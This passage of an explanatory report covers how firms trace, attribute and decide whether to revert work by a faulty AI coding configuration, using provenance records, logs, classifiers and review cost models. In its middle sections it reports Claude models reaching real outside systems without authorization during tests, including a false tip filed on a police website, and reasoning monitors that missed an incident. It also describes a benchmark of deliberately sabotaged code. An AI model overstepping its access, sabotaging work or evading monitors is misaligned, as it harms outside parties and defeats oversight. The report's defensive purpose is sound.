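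SZZ is often wrong in predictable ways. Leith notes that it can blame commits that only reformatted the code or that mixed several unrelated changes. It also works poorly when the bug is missing code. If an engineer repairs the shop's retry function by adding a four-line check and deleting nothing, plain SZZ has no line to trace.

Few error rates have been measured. Khosravani and Mockus compared line-by-line SZZ with a cruder version that attributes the bug to the previous commit to the same file. Over 357 pairs of files and fixes, the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether an AI or a person had made the suspect commit. But AI commits were rare in the sample, and the cruder method attributed 2.0% of cases to an AI, nearly twice the 1.1% that line-by-line SZZ did. The test also didn't check either method against the true causes.

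Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* applies this approach to published security flaws. It collects public advisories and finds the commit that fixed each flaw. It then uses SZZ-style blame to identify the commits that introduced the flaw, and checks those for the signatures of 40 AI tools. A language model judges whether each commit with a signature caused the flaw. *Vibe Security Radar* acknowledges that both the blame step and the model can be wrong, but gives no error rate for either.

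Between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026, Vibe Security Radar counted 78 vulnerabilities introduced by AI-written code, 43 of them of high or critical severity. It scanned 46,831 advisories but could only try to trace the 24%, about 11,200, that came with a fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives 6 cases for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. Growth in AI-written code probably explains some of this increase, but the count also depends on which tools leave marks, because the project cannot detect those that leave none.

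Few cases can be confirmed once the marks are gone, as the open-source AI agent OpenClaw shows. It had more than 300 security advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but most of the traces had been removed. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project that counts these flaws, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the team could confidently confirm only about 20 cases. If all 300 flaws had come from AI-written code, the method would have found fewer than 7% of them. Zhao thought the real total across all software was 5 to 10 times the 74 cases then confirmed, or 370 to 740. His estimate is an informed guess based on projects like OpenClaw, and it could be well off for software whose developers leave the marks in place.

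For a company with a faulty agent, tracing bugs is most useful for checking its list of what the model wrote. When an engineer traces a bug to a commit in the exposure window, that commit should have a record of who or what wrote it. If several such commits have none, the list is missing a lot.

### A firm with 10,000 commits to sort

Suppose a firm merged 10,000 commits during the exposure window. The faulty configuration wrote 6,000 of them, and people and other agents wrote the other 4,000, but the firm doesn't know this split. Suppose also, generously, that each record identifies the configuration exactly and that no commit has the wrong record.

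If the firm's records are as complete as the marks in the MIP\*=RE repository, a search finds 1,704 of the 6,000 commits (28.4%) and misses 4,296. At 95% coverage, it finds 5,700 and misses 300.

| | 28.4% coverage | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty configuration's commits found | 1,704 | 5,700 |
| Faulty configuration's commits missed | 4,296 | 300 |
| All commits outside the search results | 8,296 | 4,300 |
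| Share of those that the faulty configuration wrote | 52% | 7% |

The bottom row matters most for what the firm does next. With the poor records, a commit outside the results is still slightly more likely than not to be the faulty configuration's work, so the firm might as well recheck all 10,000 commits. At half an hour each, that would take 5,000 hours. With the good records, it can start with the 5,700 commits in the results and decide separately about the rest. Finding the last 300 faulty commits by reading all 4,300 that remain would take 2,150 hours, or about seven hours for each one found. That is probably worth doing for code that handles payments, but not for a minor internal tool. Searching by writing style or through transcripts may reduce the time needed.

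This result depends heavily on the assumption that the records are exact. If the trailer gives only the product name, the search also returns the work of sound configurations of the same product. If these wrote 2,000 of the other 4,000 commits, with the same 95% coverage, the search would return 7,600 commits, a quarter of them by mistake.

The missing records are also unlikely to be spread evenly. One team may have turned off its trailers, or one harness may have used engineers' credentials. The 300 missed commits could all be in the service that charges customers' cards, so a firm with 95% coverage overall could have almost none there. A firm should therefore measure coverage by team and by tool. It can do this in advance by having each harness make a few test commits and checking whether their records reach the main copy after the usual merge.

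### What to record in advance

The faults described in the previous section suggest a fairly short list of fields:

- the exact model identifier that the provider returned, along with the provider's identifier for each request
- the name and version of the harness
- the effort level and other settings, and a hash of the fixed part of the system prompt
- a session identifier, with the time of each message
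- the person or service for whom the agent was working
- the artifact: a commit with line ranges and content hashes, or the location of a page, script or cloud resource

A prompt hash would have changed on the day Anthropic added its unannounced length limit to Claude Code's prompt, so a customer could have dated the change without knowing what it was. Request identifiers would help with faults on the provider's servers, such as the misrouted requests of August 2025, if the provider published the identifiers of the affected requests.

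The harness or a server should write the record, not the model, because a faulty model can't be relied on to report its own work accurately. Cursor supplies example code that automatically saves a trace whenever an agent changes a file. The record also has to survive merging, so the last step is a check that runs when a pull request is merged into the main branch and attaches the record to the final commit identifier.

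Storage costs almost nothing. At two kilobytes each, records for 10,000 commits take up 20 megabytes. Transcripts are bigger. The logs from Lu and colleagues come to about a million tokens per commit, excluding cached text, most of which the agents had already sent. At four bytes per token, transcripts for 6,000 commits would take up roughly 25 gigabytes, which a cloud provider would store for about a dollar a month or less. The main expense is the time engineers spend connecting each harness to the record store and checking that updates haven't broken the connection.

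Privacy is a reasonable objection to keeping transcripts. Engineers paste customer data and passwords into prompts, and sometimes write things about colleagues that they wouldn't put in a commit message. The records can also be used to monitor how each person works. A firm can reduce both problems by keeping only the session identifier and technical fields in the record, and putting the transcript in a separate store that few people can open and that deletes it after a fixed period. The record would still include the settings and message times, so the firm could identify sessions with a long pause even after the transcript was deleted. It would lose the agent's reasoning and what the agent had been told, which some investigations will need. A year seems a sensible retention period for code that handles money, since it took weeks to establish when the faults in the previous section occurred,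 and others may take longer.

Other people object to disclosure itself. A contributor may expect a project's maintainers to reject AI-written code, and a company may worry about what its customers will think. Undoing faulty work doesn't require a public record, and a firm can keep full records internally and publish its code without them. But then outside users of that code can't search for the faulty configuration's work and have to rely on the firm to warn them. For this reason, Khosravani and Mockus favor standard AI metadata in public commits, modeled on the "Signed-off-by" line that contributors use to certify their right to submit code.

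The Linux kernel has adopted a similar rule. Its maintainers ask contributors who use AI to add an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the agent and the model version. The agent must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can make that certification, and the person who signs takes responsibility for the whole contribution. The rule makes disclosure an ordinary part of submitting a patch, which may do more than argument to get reluctant contributors to disclose. It still depends on their honesty. The trailer also has no place for the harness version or settings, so after a fault like Claude Code's caching bug, maintainers could list everything the model had helped to write but couldn't use the trailers to pick out the affected patches.

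## Finding work that carries no provenance record

When an artifact has no provenance record, stored transcripts and system logs may still show an agent creating it. If they don't, the artifact's style may suggest who wrote it. Logs are much better evidence, but they expire, while the style remains as long as the artifact does. However, style is better at showing that some agent wrote the artifact than at showing which version did.

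### Searching stored transcripts

Transcripts include an agent's tool calls, so a company that still has them can search for scripts the agent left on a shared server and wiki pages it edited, as well as its commits. The search can also show whether an agent made an unmarked commit. When an agent commits its work, Git prints the start of the new commit's identifier, and the harness normally stores that output in the transcript. The company can search the transcripts for the identifiers of its unmarked commits, or for the edited lines if a rebase has changed the identifiers.

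In 2026 Anthropic searched its transcripts for cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. It was looking for harmful actions rather than leftover files. It began with roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet; few companies will ever need to search that many. Anthropic relied on an AI agent for the search because of the number of transcripts and because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agent found three incidents, which Anthropic reported on July 30.

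The search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It was in one of another set of tests that had also had internet access. The mistake seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to read, which reading them more carefully could not have fixed.

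Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs and sessions from model training. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic, the wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

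The four incidents consisted of seven test runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. When the target is that rare, nearly everything a reviewer flags will be a false alarm. If Claude had wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would have had to check 9,200 false alarms.

The scan found the four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that it missed nothing. A search that catches 80% of such incidents would still catch all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan. The second pass also could not catch anything the first had overlooked. A company with a more common fault can test its filter by reading a random sample of the transcripts the filter discards. If it reads 300 and none shows any sign of the fault, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the discarded transcripts do. For Anthropic, 1% would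 have been 4.7 million transcripts, so no practical sample could have ruled out a fifth incident.

A search for the worst cases may also leave less serious ones unreported. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four other kinds of unintended action, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

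On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic may have spent some of that time investigating the problem after noticing it. The police had not known about the tip, but then found it in the website's records, labeled as spam. Because the tip was in another organization's system, tracing it required both organizations' records to last until October.

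Transcripts show what a model did more reliably than why it did it. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed one of the incidents, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A company that uses a model to review transcripts should therefore remove the agent's commentary for at least one pass, so that the reviewer sees only the tool calls and their results.

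### Matching cloud logs to agent sessions

Some companies don't keep transcripts, and even a complete transcript shows only what passed through the harness. If an agent starts a program that creates ten databases, the transcript may contain only the command that started the program. The cloud provider's own audit log lists requests to create, change or delete resources, with the time, the account that made each request and the resource it affected.

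These logs don't normally have a field for the AI model. To find an agent's work in one, a company joins the log to a list of agent sessions, matching on account and time:

```sql
SELECT s.session_id, e.event_time, e.action, e.resource
FROM agent_sessions AS s
JOIN cloud_events AS e
  ON e.account = s.account
 AND e.event_time BETWEEN s.start_time AND s.end_time
WHERE s.configuration = 'faulty'
ORDER BY e.event_time;
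```

The query pairs each session of the faulty configuration with every cloud request made from the same account while that session was open. At the online shop, where the session ended at six, the query would find the request that created the order database.

The query may also return work that isn't the agent's. If the agent was using the engineer's credentials, and the engineer enlarged a different database by hand at ten to five, the query returns both actions. A transcript would show which one was the agent's. Many audit logs also record the program that sent each request, which helps if the engineer used a web browser and the agent used a command-line tool.

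It is better to give each session its own identity. Amazon's cloud service, for example, lets a program name each temporary login it requests, and the audit log shows that name beside every logged action under the login. If the harness puts the session identifier in the name, the company can match actions to sessions by identifier instead of by comparing times.

The query also misses work that happens after the session. The shop's script runs at night under the scheduler's account. If the agent edited a deployment configuration, an automated deployment system may have created the new servers the next day, again under a different account. Investigators can trace such cases backward, for example from the nightly requests to the script, then to the script's owner and the time it appeared on the server, and from there to a session. But it is usually easier to list the programs and accounts the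 agent created during its sessions, then search the logs for what they did later.

Cloud services generally log administrative changes automatically, but they often log reads and writes of stored data only if the customer has turned this on. So the shop could probably find out who created the order database, but perhaps not which orders the agent changed in it.

### How long the logs last

Amazon's standard event history covers 90 days of administrative events, and customers who want more must arrange to store them. Google's cloud service keeps comparable events for 400 days but most other logs for only 30 by default. Claude Code keeps local transcripts for 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

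These periods are short compared with the delays in Anthropic's cases. A company that learned on October 7 what its agent had done on July 18 would have had nine days left to copy a log kept for 90 days. If it kept transcripts for only 30 days, it would have lost them seven weeks earlier. Anthropic found the January incident in August, at least six months after it happened, and could do so only because it still had the transcripts.

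The law doesn't help much yet. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. An amendment has postponed the start of this duty to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Most coding agents are unlikely to count as high-risk. Even a company that kept its logs for the required six months could delete the evidence of an incident like the January one before anyone looked for it.

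### Training a classifier to recognize agents' commits

Once the logs are gone, a company has only the artifacts as evidence. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, can score each commit by how likely it is that an agent wrote it.

To build a classifier, researchers collect commits whose authors they can identify, usually by agent accounts and trailers. They remove those marks so that the classifier can't rely on them. They then turn each commit into numbers, such as the length of its message, the number of files it changes and how it indents code. A learning algorithm finds the combination of these numbers that best separates agents' commits from people's. The researchers choose a threshold score above which a commit counts as an agent's, and test the classifier on commits not used in training.

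In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) used 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public repositories to train and test a classifier that distinguishes agent commits from human ones. They identified the work of five agents (Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules) by accounts and commit trailers. After filtering out other automated accounts, they treated commits with no recognized sign of AI help as human. Every test used repositories left out of the classifier's training data. In the main test, agents had made 5.9% of about 2.7 million commits.

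The best classifier relied on which words appeared in the commit message and the code. Given one random agent commit and one random human commit, it scores the agent's commit higher about 86% of the time (an AUC of 0.859, where 0.5 is chance).

The classifier's AUC of 0.859 is good enough for deciding which commits to review first, but too low for labeling them reliably. At the chosen threshold, it found half of the agents' commits, and only a third of the commits it flagged were agents' work. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because some flagged "human" commits could be unmarked agent work.

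Very little of the classifier's signal came from the code. In a typical repository, the median commit message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. When the classifier had only the code changes, its AUC fell to 0.716. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository, programming language and month, the AUC was 0.60, even with the messages included.

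Strong language models did no better at this task. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Sol 16 labeled examples and asked it to score a sample of 4,000 commits, its AUC was 0.802, about the same as the ordinary classifiers' on that sample.

A classifier that depends mostly on how agents write messages may stop working when agents start writing them differently. Horikawa and colleagues trained a second classifier, built on 32 measurements, without showing it any of Claude Code's commits. At the threshold that suited the other agents, it found 0.5% of Claude Code's work. For Copilot, the AUC of a version trained only on June 2025 data fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. Fewer of Copilot's messages followed its standard template in the months when the AUC was low, which may well explain the drop.

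A faulty configuration may change how the agent writes, which would make its work harder for a classifier to recognize. If the length limit in Claude Code's April prompt also shortened commit messages, for example, a classifier trained on March's commits would have been worst at finding the commits made under that prompt.

### Telling two versions of one model apart

To follow up a rollback, a company has to distinguish the faulty configuration's work from the work of earlier and later configurations and any other agents in use. Horikawa and colleagues' classifiers only distinguish agents' work from people's.

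Ghaleb (2026) also tried to identify which agent product wrote a pull request. The study used 33,580 pull requests from five products (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 6,618 from people. Its method, *AgenTag*, converts the description, commit messages, code and 41 measures of behavior into a point in a mathematical space. Training moves pull requests by the same author closer together and those by different authors further apart. AgenTag then attributes a new pull request to the author whose cluster is nearest, or to an unknown agent if it is far from every cluster. Ten labeled examples are enough to add a new product.

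AgenTag's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96 out of 1 for naming the product. This figure mostly reflects performance on Codex, which wrote 65% of the agents' pull requests. With all five products weighted equally, the score was 0.84. For separating AI from human work, in a test that balanced the two, it was 0.89. As with commits, nearly all the signal was in the descriptions and messages, and Ghaleb found that the code added almost nothing.

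Prose is easier to attribute. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who had written it. When texts were written entirely by AI or entirely by a person, Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of the AI texts and mistook only one of 9,687 human texts in English for AI.

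The researchers also asked AI models which model had written each text in a set of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of the texts from the other eight developers.

These results could be useful for the shop's wiki. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol at $27, so a company could afford to check every page. But the 98% figure is for naming the developer, and a faulty model and the version that replaces it after a rollback normally come from the same developer. The developer's name alone therefore isn't enough to tell which of the two wrote a page.

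An older result comes closer to what is needed. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on short C programs that models had written to order. It picked the right model out of five 95.4% of the time. It also distinguished GPT-4.1's programs from those of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, with 97.6% accuracy. The conditions were favorable. One model had written each program from start to finish, and the GPT comparison involved only two candidates, which OpenAI had released almost a year apart. In the Claude Code case of spring 2026, the sound and faulty configurations could be running the same model, and none of these results suggests that a classifier could distinguish their code.

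The company therefore has to rely on dates to separate versions. If it moved everyone to the faulty configuration on one day and off it on another, the classifier only has to find agents' commits, and the company can then select those made between the two dates. The date to use is Git's author date, which records when the author made the change, because the commit date changes when somebody recreates the commit, for example in a rebase. But if only half the engineers had updated their agent, dates won't separate the two groups' commits, and the list will include plenty of sound work.

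People's edits make attribution even harder, and neither of the 2026 studies of code set out to measure by how much. Horikawa and colleagues cite a count in which 45.1% of Claude Code's merged pull requests had undergone further changes. Their results suggest that rewriting the commit message alone would make attribution much less accurate. Without its message measurements, the 32-measurement classifier's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645. An engineer who writes a new message for a squash merge could unintentionally have much the same effect.

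A strong model can sometimes tell that the ideas in a story came from an AI, even when a person has completely rewritten the text. In a small sample of stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon 30%. This may not be true of code, since a retry function involves far fewer choices than a story does.

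### Sorting 8,296 unmarked commits

The firm with 10,000 commits and 28.4% coverage still has 8,296 unmarked commits to sort. The faulty configuration wrote 4,296 of them, though the firm doesn't know that. Suppose the firm no longer has its transcripts but has a classifier that flags 90% of the faulty configuration's commits and 10% of all other commits. Both rates are illustrative and clearly better than anything Horikawa and colleagues achieved.

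The classifier correctly flags 3,866 commits, wrongly flags 400 and misses 430, which gives it a precision of 91%. Rechecking the flagged commits at half an hour each takes about 2,130 hours, compared with 4,150 for all the unmarked commits. About one in nine of the unflagged commits also came from the faulty configuration.

Now suppose the faulty configuration had written only 400 of 8,000 unmarked commits, perhaps because one team was trying it out. The same classifier correctly flags 360 and wrongly flags 760, because 10% of the 7,600 other commits is a large number. Its precision is now 32%, although the classifier itself hasn't changed. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate (the share of other commits that the classifier wrongly flags) and *p* the share of commits that really are the faulty configuration's, then

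$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

As *p* gets smaller, false flags eventually outnumber correct ones. The last row of the table shows the case where a model sabotaged just ten commits.

| Commits to find among the unmarked ones | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,296 of 8,296 | 3,866 | 400 | 430 | 91% |
| 400 of 8,000 | 360 | 760 | 40 | 32% |
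| 10 of 8,000 | 9 | 799 | 1 | 1% |

The classifier's precision is 32%, so reverting everything it flagged would remove about two sound commits for each one from the faulty configuration. The list is still useful for deciding what to recheck. Rechecking its 1,120 commits takes 560 hours and finds 360 of the 400 that came from the faulty configuration, or about an hour and a half per commit found. Reading all 8,000 commits would take 4,000 hours, or ten hours per commit found.

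Horikawa and colleagues' best classifier had a recall of about 50% at the threshold they chose and a false positive rate, calculated from their figures, of about 6%. At those rates, the firm would find about 2,135 of the 4,296 commits, miss the other 2,161 and wrongly flag about 250 of its 4,000 other commits. This assumes that people wrote all 4,000. If sound agents had written 2,000 of them, the classifier would flag about half of those as well, which would raise the number of wrong flags to about 1,120 and lower the precision from 89% to 66%.

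A firm that knows its classifier's error rates can estimate the number of faulty commits before it rechecks any. In the 90% and 10% example, the classifier flags 51.4% of the unmarked commits. Subtracting the 10% false positive rate and dividing by 80%, the difference between the two rates, gives an estimate that 51.8% of the unmarked commits, or 4,296, are faulty.

The result is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. The firm can measure recall by removing the marks from the 1,704 commits it has already identified and counting how many the classifier finds, though teams that leave marks may work differently from teams that don't. It can measure the false positive rate on commits from before it had agents, since people must have written them. But Horikawa and colleagues found that people now write longer commit messages and make larger edits, so a classifier makes fewer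 mistakes on old human commits than on recent ones. If the firm measured a false positive rate of 10% on its old commits and the true rate was now 20%, it would overestimate the faulty configuration's output by about 500 commits.

Any remaining logs can make each flag more informative. Billing or sign-in records may show which engineers were using the agent on a given day, even if the transcripts are gone. With the illustrative rates, a flag multiplies by nine the odds that the faulty configuration produced a commit. For an engineer who used the agent for most of that day, the firm might start from an 80% chance, which a flag would raise to 97%. For an engineer who had no account with the agent, it might start from 2%, to allow for borrowed credentials and pasted code, and a flag would raise that only to 16%. This calculation assumes that the classifier is equally accurate for both engineers,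 which may be wrong because people who work with agents all day might start to write commit messages like the agents'.

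## Deciding what to revert, review again or keep

The firm with 10,000 commits now has to decide what to do with 5,970 of them: the 1,704 whose records identify the faulty configuration and the 4,266 that the classifier flagged. It can keep each commit, have someone review it again, or revert it by making a new commit that removes the old one's changes. A commit on this list is suspect but may not be faulty, because even a faulty agent does plenty of sound work and about 400 of the flagged commits came from someone else.

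### A cost for each choice

Suppose a commit has a probability *p* of containing a serious fault, which would cause a loss *L* if it stayed in the code. The expected loss from keeping the commit is then *pL*.

A review costs *c*. If there is a fault, the reviewer finds it with probability *d*, and the repair costs *f*. A fault that the reviewer misses causes the full loss. Reverting costs *v*, which covers both removing the change and doing the work again. The average costs are

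$$\text{keep} = pL \qquad \text{review} = c + p(1-d)L + pdf \qquad \text{revert} = v$$

Suppose a serious fault costs the example firm $20,000 if it stays and $500 to repair, and reverting costs $1,000. A review costs $50, which covers an AI review and 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The AI review costs $15 to $25, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic introduces agent based code review for Claude Code*. The engineer needs less than the half hour per commit used in earlier estimates because they start from the AI reviewer's findings. The firm's reviewers find half of the serious faults.

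| Chance of a serious fault | Keep | Review | Revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $40 | $71 | $1,000 |
| 2% | $400 | $255 | $1,000 |
| 20% | $4,000 | $2,100 | $1,000 |

With these figures, reviewing is cheapest when the chance of a serious fault is between about 0.5% and 9.3%. Below that range the firm should keep the commit, and above it the firm should revert without a review.

The size of the loss matters as much as the chance of a fault. Suppose a commit has a 2% chance of containing a fault. In an internal tool where the fault would cost $2,000, keeping the commit costs $40 on average and reviewing it costs $75. In a payment system where the same fault could cost $1 million, reviewing the commit costs about $10,000 on average, nearly all of it from faults the reviewer misses. Reverting it costs only $1,000, even though 98 of every 100 such commits are sound.

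The rule simplifies in two ways that favor reverting. It treats the replacement work as free of faults, but if the restored model has a 0.5% chance of introducing a serious fault, the cost of reverting rises to $1,100. It also leaves out the harm from removing something useful. Many commits are bug fixes, and reverting a good fix brings the bug back until someone fixes it again.

### Applying the rule to 5,970 commits

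If every commit on the list has a 2% chance of a serious fault, the firm should expect about 119 such faults. Keeping everything would cost $2.39 million, reviewing everything $1.52 million and reverting everything $5.97 million.

Reviewing the whole list takes about 1,490 hours, or nearly four weeks for ten engineers. The reviews cost just under $300,000, and repairs add $30,000. The other $1.19 million comes from the 60 or so faults the reviewers miss, so the firm would save far more by using a better reviewer than by using a cheaper one.

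The chance of a fault is unlikely to be the same everywhere. Suppose the faulty configuration is the one that retries payments blindly, and the firm sorts its list by what each commit changes:

| Commits | Number | Chance of a serious fault | Cheapest choice | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and retry code | 170 | 20% | Revert | $170,000 |
| Other production code | 4,000 | 2% | Review | $1,020,000 |
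| Tests, comments and minor tools | 1,800 | 0.2% | Keep | $72,000 |

The average chance across the list is still about 2%, but the total cost is now $1.26 million, down from $1.50 million for reviewing all three groups, and the firm needs only 1,000 hours of engineers' time. The true saving is probably larger, because a fault in payment code tends to cost more than $20,000 and a fault in a test much less. Within the middle group, engineers should start with the commits where *pL* is highest, since faulty code keeps running while it waits for review.

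The firm can estimate *p* by reviewing a random sample first. If its reviewers catch half of all serious faults and find two in 200 commits, the best estimate is that the sample contains four, or 2%. With so few faults found, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. But reviewing is the cheapest option across most of that range, so the firm can act on even this rough estimate.

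### How many faults a second review finds

The firm's suspect commits were reviewed before they were merged, so it needs to know how well reviewers find faults that an earlier review missed. Finding these is harder than finding faults in new code, because the first review will have caught many of the obvious ones.

An AI reviewer can find many of the bugs that human reviewers missed. The developers of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), tested it on the bugs behind the 1,000 most recent commits labeled as fixes. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, and Sashiko found 53.6% of them using the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*. The test leaves out every bug that human reviewers caught, so it can't support the developers' suggestion that Sashiko is in some sense already better than people. Somebody also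 eventually noticed every bug in the test, and those still undiscovered may be harder to find.

Other tests give lower figures. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, gave eight leading models 350 pull requests on which people had already commented. When the models saw only the changed lines, they found between 15% and 31% of the issues that people had raised. The detection rate makes a large difference to the cost rule:

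| Share of serious faults found | Cost of review when *p* is 2% | Range of *p* in which review is cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $392 | 1.7% to 5.6% |
| 31% | $329 | 0.8% to 6.8% |
| 50% | $255 | 0.5% to 9.3% |
| 90% | $99 | 0.3% to 39% |

At 15%, reviewing a commit saves the firm only $8 compared with keeping it.

How much the reviewer can see also matters. While investigating Claude Code's caching bug, which earlier reviews had missed, Anthropic ran its code-review tool on the pull requests that had introduced it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the other repositories it needed to understand the change, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then began adding support for extra repositories to the tool. The test covered a single bug whose location was already known, so it can't provide a detection rate. But the two models came out about two months apart, and a firm could reasonably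 review important code again when a stronger model appears.

Deliberate faults are a separate problem. The Auditing Sabotage Bench, released in April 2026, consists of nine machine-learning research projects. Each has an honest version, which reproduces a published finding, and one or two sabotaged versions, which change that finding. An auditor receives the paper and one version of the code, which has an even chance of being sabotaged. The auditor estimates the probability of sabotage and proposes up to five fixes, in order of preference.

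The best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an AUROC (the same measure as the commit classifiers' AUC) of 0.77, meaning it would rate a random sabotaged version as more suspicious than a random honest one 77% of the time. Gemini's first proposed fix was right for 42% of the sabotaged versions, and its top five included the right one for 53%.

People who worked with AI assistance for two hours had an AUROC of 0.68. Their first fix was right 38% of the time, and at least one of their five fixes was right 54% of the time. They said two hours was not long, so these figures may understate what a team with more time could do.

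The fix rate is the better guide to *d*, because engineers can't repair a fault until they have located it. Even then, someone has to try up to five proposals. The AUROC can't go into the cost rule directly, because it measures how well an auditor ranks versions but doesn't set how suspicious a version must be before anyone acts.

A firm that plants bugs to test its own reviewers can be misled by the results. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 100 small changes with planted bugs and 50 real bug-fix pull requests. The best model's F1 score was 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. The gap is probably exaggerated, because a program guessed where each real bug had been from the lines that the fix changed, and one of the three researchers works for a company with a review product. The real changes were also much longer, with a median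 of 117 lines compared with 5, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of realism. Even so, a reviewer's score on bugs planted in short changes is a poor basis for deciding what to keep.

A better method, which Sashiko's developers used, is to list bugs the firm has fixed in the past year, find the commits that introduced them, and count how many the reviewer catches without access to the fixes. The models in the tests above mostly date from the first months of 2026, and current ones are considerably stronger, so a firm that runs this test now may well find that its reviewer catches more than half of the bugs.

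Repeating a review with the same reviewer helps less than it would if the reviews were independent. Three independent reviews, each with a 50% chance of finding a fault, would together find 87.5% of faults. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran four review setups three times each on eight pieces of code with planted defects. Each setup found the defect in between 9 and 22 of its 24 runs. In 21 of the 32 combinations of setup and code, all three runs found the defect or all three missed it. Independent runs with the same overall success rates would have agreed in about 14 combinations. The study is very small, and Kwon found no significant difference between the setups, but it suggests that some defects are consistently hard for a given reviewer to find and that repeating the review won't help much with those.

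### What false alarms add to the cost

Reviewers often object to sound code, though the rule assumes they never do. In the experiment described in METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written changes along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of the accepted changes. They could request revisions for poor style as well as actual faults, so they were not claiming a serious bug in all of the other 32%.

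AI reviewers have a similar problem. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models that judge whether code meets its requirements tend to describe plausible failures that have no basis in the code. They often cite errors at the edges of a permitted range, apparently because these are common in real programs.

Estimates of how often review tools raise false alarms vary a lot. Sashiko's developers put their tool's rate within 20%, based on a limited manual check, and daily.dev reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings from the company's review tool as incorrect. The second figure would not include incorrect findings that engineers ignored without marking.

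False alarms can make reviewing the wrong choice if the firm automatically reverts every commit that reviewers object to. Suppose reviewers object to 32% of sound commits, and a commit has a 2% chance of a serious fault. False alarms then add about $314 to the average cost of a review, bringing it to $569, which is more than the $400 cost of keeping the commit unreviewed. If an engineer instead spends an hour checking each objection before any revert, false alarms add only about $31.

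### The University of Minnesota commits

Linux maintainers had to make these choices in 2021, when they lost trust in everything the University of Minnesota had contributed. In August 2020, researchers there had sent the kernel's developers a few patches (proposed changes) under false names to test whether reviewers would accept deliberate flaws. In April 2021, researchers at the university sent another batch of poor patches, and many maintainers suspected a second experiment.

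On April 21, 2021, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman proposed reverting every commit from a University of Minnesota email address and checking afterward which had been valid. According to *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* (Kroah-Hartman, 2021), 190 of the reverts were easy, and another 68 commits needed manual review. Some of those 68 could not be reverted because other developers had already removed or repaired them.

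Other maintainers objected almost at once. By that night, people had asked for 24 of the 190 proposed reverts to be dropped, according to a message quoted in *revert series of umn.edu commits* (Kroah-Hartman, 2021). Jason Gunthorpe worried that the mass revert would do the kernel more harm than the experiment had. Doug Ledford agreed, and pointed out that the search had missed the addresses the researchers had used to send the deliberately bad patches. In the same thread, Kozlowski (2021) suggested that anyone who valued a commit could save it by reviewing it.

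The proposed reverts became, in effect, a list of commits to check, and Kroah-Hartman dropped a revert whenever a reviewer found the original commit valid, as the kernel developer Ted Ts'o explained in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

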